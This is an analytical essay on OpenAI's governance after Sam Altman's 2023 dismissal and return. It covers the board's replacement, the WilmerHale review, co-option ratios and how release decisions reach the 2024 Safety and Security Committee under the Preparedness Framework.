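Altman had asked for a board seat during the talks, but the old board refused. He and Brockman therefore returned as employees, without seats on the new board. In messages to the staff, Altman and Taylor called the three-person board "initial", promised to enlarge it, and announced that an independent committee of directors would oversee a review of what had happened. They also said that Microsoft, which had previously had no place on the board, would have a non-voting observer.

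The old directors reversed Altman's dismissal and gave up three of their four seats. In exchange, they kept Altman and Brockman off the board for the time being, were promised a review, and kept D'Angelo, who knew what had led to the vote, as a director. These concessions were real, but most of them could be temporary. A later board could restore Altman's seat by a simple vote, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever could return only if their successors invited them.

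### Testimony about Altman's honesty

Toner testified by video that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, as Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, then a director, also said the board had voiced extreme concern about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication".

McCauley grouped her concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. She described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. She had also come to doubt whether the nonprofit's board still meaningfully oversaw the company it controlled, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

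In her 2024 interview, Toner also accused Altman of not telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She also accused him of giving directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions. She said the directors took years to act because Altman had an innocent explanation for each incident.

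Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

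The agreement of four witnesses carries weight, but less than four separate investigations would, because the independent directors relied on Sutskever's memo and Sutskever relied on Murati. Sutskever and Murati have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies. The complaint about the ChatGPT launch is the best supported, because the directors knew firsthand whether anyone had told them about it. The disputes among executives are harder to assess from outside.

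Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the board fired Altman over a lack of trust, not over AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which carried out the promised review, later came to a similar conclusion. But the two issues overlap. A board that is supposed to judge whether a model is safe depends on what the chief executive tells it about testing, so directors can't do that job if they can't trust him.

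### Why a board with the legal power to dismiss lost

The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for his replacement or make Microsoft continue to support the company. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman later said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure of its own (quoted in California Insider).

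Employees risked little by leaving, since AI researchers were in great demand and Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Staying could lose them money, because part of their pay was OpenAI equity and they had been about to sell some of it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites reports that outside investors were pulling out of the sale and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead, closing in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's $29 billion.

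Microsoft had similar power over OpenAI. It owned a large stake and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Earlier in 2023, Altman had said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft had no vote on the dismissal, but together with the employees it could move most of OpenAI's staff and know-how elsewhere and leave the directors in charge of very little.

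The board made its position worse by not preparing an explanation. Murati, its own choice as interim chief executive, asked for a fuller explanation. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour and called the directors' conduct "amateur city", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). The directors had 52 pages of material, but it would have been hard to publish. Much of it was screenshots from Murati, who was running the company and wanted Altman back, and some of its claims rested on hearsay. Employees who heard no details from the board could believe the people who phoned them about a coup.

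The directors had no committed successor either. Their interim chief executive hoped for her predecessor's return, so she could hardly rally the staff behind his removal, and the board replaced her before the weekend was over. Sutskever later blamed the board's inexperience for the rush and said it had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". His criticism is more credible than Nadella's in one respect, since he had wanted the dismissal and had spent a year thinking about it. It also applies to Sutskever himself, who avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's offer.

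### The amoral drift argument

The Harvard Law Review chapter explains the board's defeat as an example of a general problem with mission-driven AI companies. It adapts a theory from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments over time "amoral drift."

In the original theory, the pressure comes from shareholders. Suppose a company avoids polluting, and a bidder offers to buy it at a higher price because the company would make more money by polluting. Many shareholders may dislike pollution, but each has so few shares that selling them will hardly affect the outcome, so nobody feels responsible and they sell. The directors expect this, so they start polluting first to make the company a less attractive target. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise share value. The usual remedy is to shield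 the board from shareholders, for instance by putting a charitable foundation in control.

OpenAI had already adopted that remedy, but the chapter argues that the company still created a more dangerous group, "superstakeholders". Start-ups have little cash, so they pay for scarce talent and services with equity. Employees who earn only a salary have reason to prefer a stable company to a risky one, because they would lose their jobs if it failed and earn nothing extra if it did very well. Equity reverses this preference by giving employees and suppliers a shareholder's interest in future profits. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also cripple the company by leaving.

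OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was so high that it could hardly have restrained anyone's behaviour in 2023. A cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would have allowed it $1.3 trillion, according to the chapter.

The chapter proposes two changes to how companies pay staff. A company could grant more shares if it meets safety targets, or it could pay staff in cash raised from bonds that cost the company more if it abandons its mission. Both would be hard to carry out, because shares usually vest within a few years, while some AI risks may take decades to appear, and few investors want to buy such bonds. According to the chapter, a public benefit corporation would probably not have resisted the pressure any better.

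This is a persuasive account of who had leverage in November 2023, but it is weaker on motive. The chapter includes the caveat that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. People who sign a letter to save their employer may want to protect their shares, but they may also trust their chief executive, fear for their projects or follow their colleagues. Sutskever is a counterexample, because he voted for the dismissal despite owning a stake that was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. He testified that on the day after the dismissal, he had not been worried about losing his equity.

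The episode is also an imperfect test of the theory of amoral drift, which predicts that a board will lose when it puts the mission ahead of profit. The directors dismissed a chief executive they did not trust, without presenting employees with a choice between a safer product and a more profitable one. The same employees might have reacted differently to a documented decision to delay a dangerous model, though the theory gives good reason to doubt it, since a long delay would also lower the value of their shares.

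Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School raise the opposite concern, arguing that arrangements like OpenAI's let unelected directors override investors' interests, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026). OpenAI's directors formally had that power in 2023, but their override lasted less than a week.

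### Punished for using its power, or replaced for using it badly?

The directors used their most important power, dismissing the chief executive, and lost their seats within days, before anyone had investigated whether they were right. This order of events is one reason to see their replacement as punishment. The review came after Altman had returned, so it was very unlikely to lead to his removal again. Toner says a company lawyer threatened her with legal liability if she stayed. In 2024 she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that, in their experience, self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

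There is also a good case that the board's own mistakes brought it down. It acted on evidence it had only partly checked, surprised nearly everyone whose cooperation it needed, and could not explain its decision even to the executive it had just promoted. OpenAI's lawyers have also suggested bias. At Sutskever's deposition, they raised Toner's association with the funder Open Philanthropy and the funder's family links to Anthropic's founders. Sutskever knew little about Toner's association, and the link is too indirect to show that she wanted to help a competitor. Still, she had recently praised Anthropic in print, and days later the board was discussing a merger with it. Employees could reasonably have found that alarming.

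D'Angelo's place on the new board looks like the result of bargaining in which each side needed to show that it had not given in completely. If the deal had been meant only to remove the directors behind the dismissal, he should have gone too, because he had voted for it and had probably asked for the memo. He was also an odd choice to keep if the aim was to remove directors with conflicts of interest, given his competing chatbot.

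The directors lost so quickly because they were incompetent. A better board could have checked the memo's claims, lined up a chief executive who wanted the job and given the staff concrete examples of what Altman had done. That would have improved its chances, perhaps by a lot, but it might still have lost. Microsoft's offer and the share sale would still have existed, so employees with guaranteed jobs elsewhere and valuable shares could have refused to accept the decision.

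Inexperience also does not explain why the directors were replaced. The board could have added seasoned directors and kept the old ones, since the departure of Altman and Brockman had opened two more seats. The staff who signed the letter wanted the directors to resign, so this milder option may never have been available. Their demand supports the view that the directors lost their seats largely because they had dismissed Altman. According to Infobae, when Toner was asked on a podcast in November 2026 whether she would do the same again, she said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful.

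### What triggered the change, and who chose the successors

Changing a board right after it has refused a chief executive something needs a strong justification. OpenAI had one because it was close to losing its workforce, which in Delaware's terms was a real threat and not a pretext. But unlike an outside danger such as a lawsuit or a product failure, this threat came from the people who gained from the remedy. Altman would have led the new group at Microsoft, the employees would have followed him, and Microsoft would have employed them all. If such a threat were a sufficient reason, any chief executive with a loyal enough staff could have the board replaced.

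The choice of successors is more mixed. Legally, the old directors chose the new ones. Questioned by his lawyer at the trial, Altman confirmed that the outgoing board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed the new board. The old directors kept him off the new board and kept one of their own on it, so they had more say than the losing side did in most of the court-packing cases described earlier. However, they negotiated while their company was collapsing, so their consent is weaker evidence than usual that they approved of the new directors.

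Nadella testified that he and his colleagues at Microsoft had discussed 14 possible directors who might join if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined. Nadella called these suggestions, but they would have been difficult to ignore coming from the company that supplied OpenAI's computers and had just offered jobs to its entire staff. The testimony does not show that Microsoft picked the new board, but an investor with no formal right to choose directors was screening candidates for a nonprofit whose structure was meant to keep it independent of investors.

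At least two of the three directors on the new board had joined under Altman, a co-option measure of at least 0.67. This figure overstates his influence, because the old directors had agreed to both newcomers. Toner had also joined under Altman, in 2021, and became one of his strongest critics.

The new directors had less background in AI safety than the people they replaced. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried at the time because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) quotes advisers on corporate boards who found the board too small and short of people who understood AI, and notes that it no longer included any women. The advisers credited Taylor and Summers with bringing order, a reasonable priority for a company that had had three chief executives in a week.

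One of these specialists, Patricia Lenkov, also advised the directors to "communicate their unequivocal support for Sam Altman" to calm the staff. Taylor and Summers had meanwhile become the committee that would oversee the review of his dismissal. If they had publicly committed to Altman, they would have found it hard to judge fairly whether the old board had been right to remove him. Both men also owed their seats to the deal that had given him his job back.

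## The outside review and OpenAI's new board of March 2024

On Friday, 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review of Sam Altman's dismissal was over. The board declared its full confidence in him and in Greg Brockman, returned Altman to his seat and elected three new members. According to a 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarised in Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, the old directors had demanded an inquiry into Altman's conduct when they agreed to resign. Their successors decided who would run the inquiry and how much to tell the public.

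### How the inquiry worked

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who had joined in November, made up the special committee. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that they interviewed "several leading law firms" and picked two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. The committee retained the firm on 8 December 2023, and the review took three months.

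The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with the old directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They also evaluated "various corporate actions", which OpenAI did not name. The review covered complaints that had reached the old board and other issues the lawyers identified. They briefed the special committee several times on their progress and conclusions.

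The committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Until the new directors arrived, the full board was just Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, so the committee held two of the three votes on its own recommendation. D'Angelo's vote is more informative because he had voted to dismiss Altman and had received Ilya Sutskever's memo, yet Taylor described the board's conclusion as unanimous. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about the evidence or decided that OpenAI could not survive a second dismissal.

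Many of the witnesses still worked for Sam Altman, whom WilmerHale was investigating. One person the firm interviewed told The Washington Post that it offered no way to share information confidentially. Sutskever had sent his memo as a disappearing message because he feared a leak, and employees with similar fears may well have withheld information.

### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. It contains these findings:

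- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the events of 17 November.
- The old board's public statement that day accurately gave its decision and its reasons.
- The old board believed that dismissing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.
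- The old board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to address its concerns.
- The old board "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman", but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Newspapers simplified the last finding. The Japan Times headlined its article *OpenAI’s Sam Altman returns to board after probe clears him* (2024), although the text said more carefully that he was cleared of wrongdoing that would have mandated his dismissal. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, wrote that the review had found "the board should not have fired Altman". WilmerHale's published findings do not include that conclusion. Very little short of a crime would "mandate" removal, but a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and OpenAI's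 2016 bylaws let the board remove its president with or without cause.

Gerut also pointed out that OpenAI never explained what caused the loss of trust, which is the largest gap in the summary. In November 2023, the old board had accused Altman of lacking candour. WilmerHale confirmed that this was the board's real reason for firing him, but the summary contains no finding on whether the accusation was true. According to Mint, a person close to the inquiry told The New Yorker that the lawyers had not found Altman to be "a George Washington cherry tree of integrity", a reference to the legend that the young Washington could not tell a lie.

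The finding about safety matches a post, quoted by Fortune, that Helen Toner wrote soon after leaving the board, saying the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. But the finding explains only why four directors voted as they did and does not establish that OpenAI's safety practices were sound or that Altman reported on them honestly. Taylor blurred this difference when he told reporters on a call that the review had found no evidence of safety wrongdoing, as The Washington Post reported.

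The New Yorker later reported that as Tasha McCauley left a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board and had not mentioned it, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Trust and safety were hard to separate in this incident, because a director could object to the release, to Altman's silence or to both. The published findings do not mention it.

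### Taylor and Summers by the Oracle standard

Under the Oracle ruling, the members of a special committee have to prove their independence, and Taylor and Summers would probably have failed. They had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back, and they were now judging its main term. Concluding that the old board was right would have cast doubt on the deal that gave them their seats.

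During the crisis, Altman himself proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to Microsoft's executives, according to GeekWire's report on messages made public through Musk's lawsuit. So he had suggested both people who later oversaw the investigation of him. The two Stanford professors in the Oracle case had a weaker connection to the people they investigated, and the court still found it too close.

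The same exchange contains evidence in the committee's favour. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers "given my conversations with him", and called the arrangement "bullshit" that he would put up with to save the company. Altman sounds more like he was accepting a compromise than choosing a friend, although a court would want to know what those conversations were about. The old directors had also agreed to both committee members. D'Angelo, the only other director, could hardly have replaced them, because he would have been reviewing his own vote.

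Taylor and Summers broke no rule by serving. The Oracle test applies when a committee asks a court to end a lawsuit that shareholders have brought on the company's behalf. OpenAI's committee did not need a judge's approval for anything, so nobody with authority over it ever questioned its members about their ties.

Hiring WilmerHale only partly solved this problem. An outside firm brings skill and has a reputation to protect, but its client decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. The Oracle committee also had outside lawyers. OpenAI wrote that the special committee gave the firm "the resources and authority necessary to conduct a comprehensive review". According to thezvi's summary of The New Yorker's reporting, Altman got Taylor and Summers to limit the inquiry to narrow claims about possible crimes and to look for a way to acquit him. Thezvi is a severe critic of Altman. The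 published description of the review also suggests a wider scope, since it mentions management and governance issues. Settling the disagreement would require seeing WilmerHale's instructions.

The board could have avoided much of this by letting the departing directors approve the choice of law firm, or by asking someone with no seat on the board to receive the findings.

### The exchange in The Economist

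Toner and McCauley defended Altman's dismissal in The Economist on 26 May 2024. They wrote that the board had a duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission" (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). They also thought that events since their departure, such as Altman's return to the board and the exit of senior safety staff, were a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself.

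Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They said that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues and consistently collegial with his management team". The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that they cited WilmerHale's findings and noted that Toner and McCauley had taken part in the review. They also agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation.

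Toner had said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Taylor and Summers responded that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for eight months, that ChatGPT was a research project, and that nobody could have foreseen its commercial success. This is a fair account of how the launch looked in November 2022, and it explains why Altman might have thought it too minor to mention, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that he did not mention it.

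The two new directors' praise for Altman is evidence in his favor because they had dealt with him directly. It is relevant to another of Toner's allegations, reported by Transformer, that executives had gone to the old board and accused Altman of "psychological abuse". But Taylor and Summers were investigating Altman for about half of those six months, which gave him good reason to be open with them and pleasant to his managers. Toner also said, as quoted in Fortune (2024), that the old directors took years to stop believing Altman, so six good months with the new directors don't contradict her account.

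By vouching for Altman in print, Taylor and Summers also made themselves poor candidates to reopen the inquiry if new evidence appeared.

### The new directors and rules

Under the November 2023 deal, the three-person board was to appoint up to six more members, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. The board added four in March 2024.

| Director | Background | Joined |
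|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury Secretary | November 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Before November 2023 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive and chair of Instacart | March 2024 |
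| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Rejoined March 2024 |

OpenAI named Altman to the board but not Brockman, although Gerut reported that both would rejoin. Altman and Microsoft had both wanted seats on the enlarged board, according to Fortune (2023), but only Altman got one. The old directors' main concession from Altman, that he would return without a board seat, had lasted three and a half months.

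The three new directors addressed some of the criticism of the November board, which had been small and all male. They had run large organisations and dealt with regulators, and Seligman was an experienced lawyer. If this board ever dismissed Altman, investors and employees would find it harder to call the directors amateurs. But OpenAI listed no experience in AI research or AI safety for any of the three. They were also busy, with five other corporate board seats between them and Simo running Instacart.

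OpenAI announced four changes to its governance at the same time:

- a new set of corporate governance guidelines
- a stronger conflict-of-interest policy
- an anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors
- additional board committees, including one on mission and strategy.

The stricter conflict policy and the hotline correspond to known complaints. The policy could have forced an earlier discussion of Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which Toner said he had not disclosed to the board. The hotline gives employees a safer way to report concerns than screenshots passed from one executive to another. But it helps directors only if reports reach them without going through executives, and OpenAI did not say who would receive the reports.

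OpenAI did not announce any new power for the board to stop or delay the executives' decisions, though the directors could still dismiss the chief executive. It also did not announce a rule about what he had to tell them before a product launch, which would have been the obvious remedy for the complaint about ChatGPT.

### Working out the co-option ratio

The co-option ratio is the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. Altman took office twice, in 2019 and in November 2023. Both calculations below include him among the seven directors but don't count him as co-opted, because the ratio concerns whether other directors owe their seats to him.

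Counting from 2019, five directors arrived after he did: Taylor, Summers, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo.

5 ÷ 7 = 0.71

Only the three directors elected in March 2024 joined the board after Altman's return. Taylor and Summers joined as part of the deal that brought him back.

3 ÷ 7 = 0.43

Excluding Altman from the total gives figures of 0.83 and 0.50. The first calculation also assumes that D'Angelo was already a director when Altman became chief executive. If he was not, the result is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86.

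The gap between 0.71 and 0.43 comes entirely from Taylor and Summers, the two members of the special committee. The first calculation describes the board better because Altman had proposed both men himself. The second assumes that he had no part in choosing the board he returned to.

The ratio is most useful for comparing this board with the one that dismissed Altman. Of the six directors in November 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were co-founders, and Toner had joined under Altman. If McCauley and D'Angelo were already directors when he took office, only Toner was co-opted, for a ratio of 1 ÷ 6. On that assumption, co-option rose from 0.17 to 0.71 in less than four months. The research on American public companies suggests that the later board would provide weaker supervision. However, most of those companies changed their boards gradually, while OpenAI replaced most of its board in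 one crisis.

The ratio shows when directors joined, not who wanted them on the board. Altman had no vote on the March appointments because he was not yet a director again, and OpenAI did not say who had suggested the three candidates. Tech Brew later described the board as "filled with Altman's allies", which may be true, but joining dates can't establish it. A version of the ratio that weights directors by years of service gives almost the opposite impression. It would have been low in March 2024, because every co-opted director had served for less than four months, and would have risen each year that the same people stayed.

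### Was there a written report?

Toner complained in 2024 that OpenAI had not published the full results of the review, The Decoder reported. Two years later, The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale had given its findings only in oral briefings, so there was no written report to publish. Current and former employees told the magazine that they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed.

Altman told The New Yorker that he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage that thezvi quotes. Some board members said that doubts about the review's integrity might create "a need for another investigation". That person and the board members were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they had a stake in the dispute.

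OpenAI's approach can reasonably be defended. The special committee released a summary, which companies often don't do after an internal inquiry, although it named only the old board's failings. A written report would also have carried a legal risk. Musk had already sued OpenAI, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was examining whether the company had misled investors. An opponent in a lawsuit may try to obtain whatever a company's lawyers write. In July 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

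But OpenAI also used the review in public to defend Altman, which is harder to justify if nobody outside the company can check it. Musk's lawyers accused OpenAI of revealing the helpful parts of its lawyers' privileged work and keeping the rest secret. Before the trial, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to testify that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. It barred them from saying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because the court would then have needed a "mini-trial on the investigation itself".

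The judge did not rule that the review was biased or inadequate. Her order lists the five exhibits in dispute: the board's draft resolutions, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Mira Murati. None is a report by WilmerHale. This fits The New Yorker's account, but OpenAI could have withheld a report as privileged.

The public record shows how many documents the lawyers read, but not which accusations they tested or what they concluded about each one. The 30,000 documents may well have been enough to determine, for example, whether Altman misrepresented a safety review, as Sutskever claimed. Directors who joined later, if they had no report to read, had to rely on what colleagues remembered and chose to tell them. GeekWire reported that Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein. His departure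 left Taylor as the only one of the review's two supervisors still on the board.

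## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024

On 28 May 2024, two days after Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley criticised OpenAI's self-governance in The Economist, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. The committee included Sam Altman and could only make recommendations. In September the board rebuilt it without him and gave it a role in delaying the release of models. Most of what outsiders know about the committee comes from OpenAI's own documents, which differ on whether the committee can delay a release by itself.

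### The committee of May 2024

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024), news had emerged a few days earlier that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company. McKay's *OpenAI Forms Safety and Security Committee* linked the new committee to the scrutiny that followed such departures.

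Four directors, including Altman, led OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Bret Taylor chaired both the committee and the board. The committee's job was to advise on safety decisions, not to do research, so it could not replace the Superalignment team and depended on research like that team's for evidence. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, therefore made a misleading comparison between the two by writing that Altman would lead "a new team with the same charge".

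Besides Taylor and Altman, the committee included the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman and five senior employees, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for OpenAI. The directors could question the people who knew the models best, but those people were also assessing their own departments in front of their chief executive.

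The committee had 90 days to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safety processes before reporting to the full board. OpenAI had just begun training its next major model. The company said it would also consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. The full board could hardly review the committee's work independently, because four of its seven members sat on the committee, enough to carry any vote if they agreed.

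Two more directors joined both the board and the committee that summer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. In August, OpenAI (2024) appointed Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter filled a gap in AI safety experience, since OpenAI had listed none for the three directors it added in March. In 2023, his research group had developed automated ways to bypass language models' safeguards.

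Kolter was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up specialising in AI safety and security. AI developers are natural customers for such a company, so he would have a conflict of interest if OpenAI became one.

### The change of September 2024

OpenAI published the results of the review on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee" of four directors, with Kolter as chair. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer members.

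The change followed the committee's own recommendations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body* (2024). Altman sat on both the committee that proposed a new one without him and the board that accepted the proposal. That is some evidence of repair, since a chief executive who wanted to pack the committee would more likely have kept his seat. But he may have had little choice after the criticism in May. OpenAI was also raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024), and investors may have found a committee without him reassuring.

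Nobody from outside the company's leadership had a formal say in choosing the committee's four members. Three of them had joined the board after Altman returned as chief executive, giving the committee a co-option ratio of 0.75. Altman was already a director again when Nakasone and Kolter joined. The fourth member, D'Angelo, was on the board before Altman's return and had voted to dismiss him in 2023.

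| | May 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Directors Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, plus five employees; Nakasone and Kolter joined later | Directors Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman |
| Powers | Recommendations on critical safety and security decisions | Oversight of model launches "along with the full board", including authority to delay a release; approval of a new framework for launches |
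| Information | Senior safety and security staff as members; outside consultants | Briefings from company leadership; regular reports on testing and on models already released; contact with safety and security teams |
| Reporting line | Recommendations to the full board, where committee members held most of the seats | A committee of the board; the full board also receives periodic safety briefings |

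The new committee was more independent than the old one but probably had less direct access to safety evidence. The old committee had included the head of preparedness, whereas the new members would hear about safety tests mainly from the executives who wanted to launch the product. Regular contact with the safety teams could partly make up for this. OpenAI did not say whether the committee would have its own staff, budget or advisers.

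The September announcement also described the committee's review of the launch criteria and test results for o1, a new model designed to reason through problems before answering. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 by then, so Altman was presumably still a member during at least part of the review. The o1 launch is therefore weak evidence of how the new committee would act.

### The five recommendations

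OpenAI adopted all five of the committee's recommendations:

1. Establish independent governance for safety and security.
2. Strengthen security measures.
3. Be transparent about safety work.
4. Collaborate with external organisations.
5. Unify the company's safety frameworks for developing and monitoring models.

OpenAI named the committee's members, so outsiders can easily confirm that the membership changed, but they cannot see whether the committee acts independently. OpenAI did not promise to publish the committee's minutes or announce delays to releases. Without that information, outsiders could not distinguish a committee that approves everything from one that settles its objections before launch.

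Transparency is also fairly easy to check. OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, risks and testing, so anyone can notice if one is late or missing. But OpenAI was already publishing them before the review, and it promised only to "look for more ways to share and explain our safety work".

OpenAI works with outside organisations that could contradict it, and has named Los Alamos National Laboratory and the AI Safety Institutes of the United States and Britain. Quartz reported that an August 2024 agreement would give the US government access to new models before and after their release. If OpenAI withheld a model, officials would know, though they might not tell the public.

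The security measures are the hardest to verify because outsiders would mostly learn about them if they failed. OpenAI said it was adding staff to its round-the-clock security teams and restricting the flow of information inside the company. It also said it was considering an industry centre for sharing information about threats, but did not commit to creating one.

OpenAI published a revised framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025, but it is unclear whether the committee approved it. In September 2024, OpenAI had written that the committee would approve an integrated framework for launches. Under the 2025 document, an internal advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate decides. The document doesn't mention approval by the committee. The committee may have approved the revised framework privately, or OpenAI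 may have meant a different framework in its 2024 statement.

### How a release decision reaches the committee

The Preparedness Framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

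Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can ask for deeper testing, including by outside experts. It judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. "High" means the model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" means it could create a new kind of threat.

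A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. Staff write a Safeguards Report describing these safeguards, the ways the model could cause harm and the risk that would remain. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. For Critical models, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified them.

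The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He can reject the advisory group's recommendation, accept the remaining risk or decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". He also appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The Safety and Security Committee receives a decision after people chosen by Altman have assessed the evidence and Altman or his delegate has decided.

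The committee can review that decision and require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership. But under the framework, it is the full board that "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

OpenAI had described this power differently earlier. In September 2024, it gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee itself "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Two months later, the framework mentioned only the board's power to reverse decisions.

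If the committee could delay a release on its own, it would have needed a majority of its four members, or three votes. If the full board had to agree, a delay would have needed five votes on the nine-member board of September 2024, so even a unanimous committee would have needed support from at least one of the other five directors, who included Altman. The public documents left unclear which rule applied during the committee's first year. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the committee's role.

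Under either reading, a release goes ahead unless directors step in. The framework does not require Altman to wait for a review, so committee members have to learn of a problem and agree to act before the launch date. If major releases needed the committee's approval, the executives would have to act first, by seeking it. Timing matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because the company cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

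The committee's right to demand information has a similar weakness. A director who doesn't suspect a problem may not think to ask for the Safeguards Report, and would then have to rely on briefings from the executives. Toner had accused Altman of giving the old board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions, and the new procedure would not necessarily have prevented this. Employees can report concerns through an internal policy, but under the framework those reports do not go to the committee.

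The Safety Advisory Group could have given directors a more direct source of information. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* said the group was meant to help both the company's leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions, but in the 2025 version its recommendations go to the leadership. OpenAI could easily strengthen the Safety and Security Committee by sending it the group's reports at the same time as the chief executive receives them.

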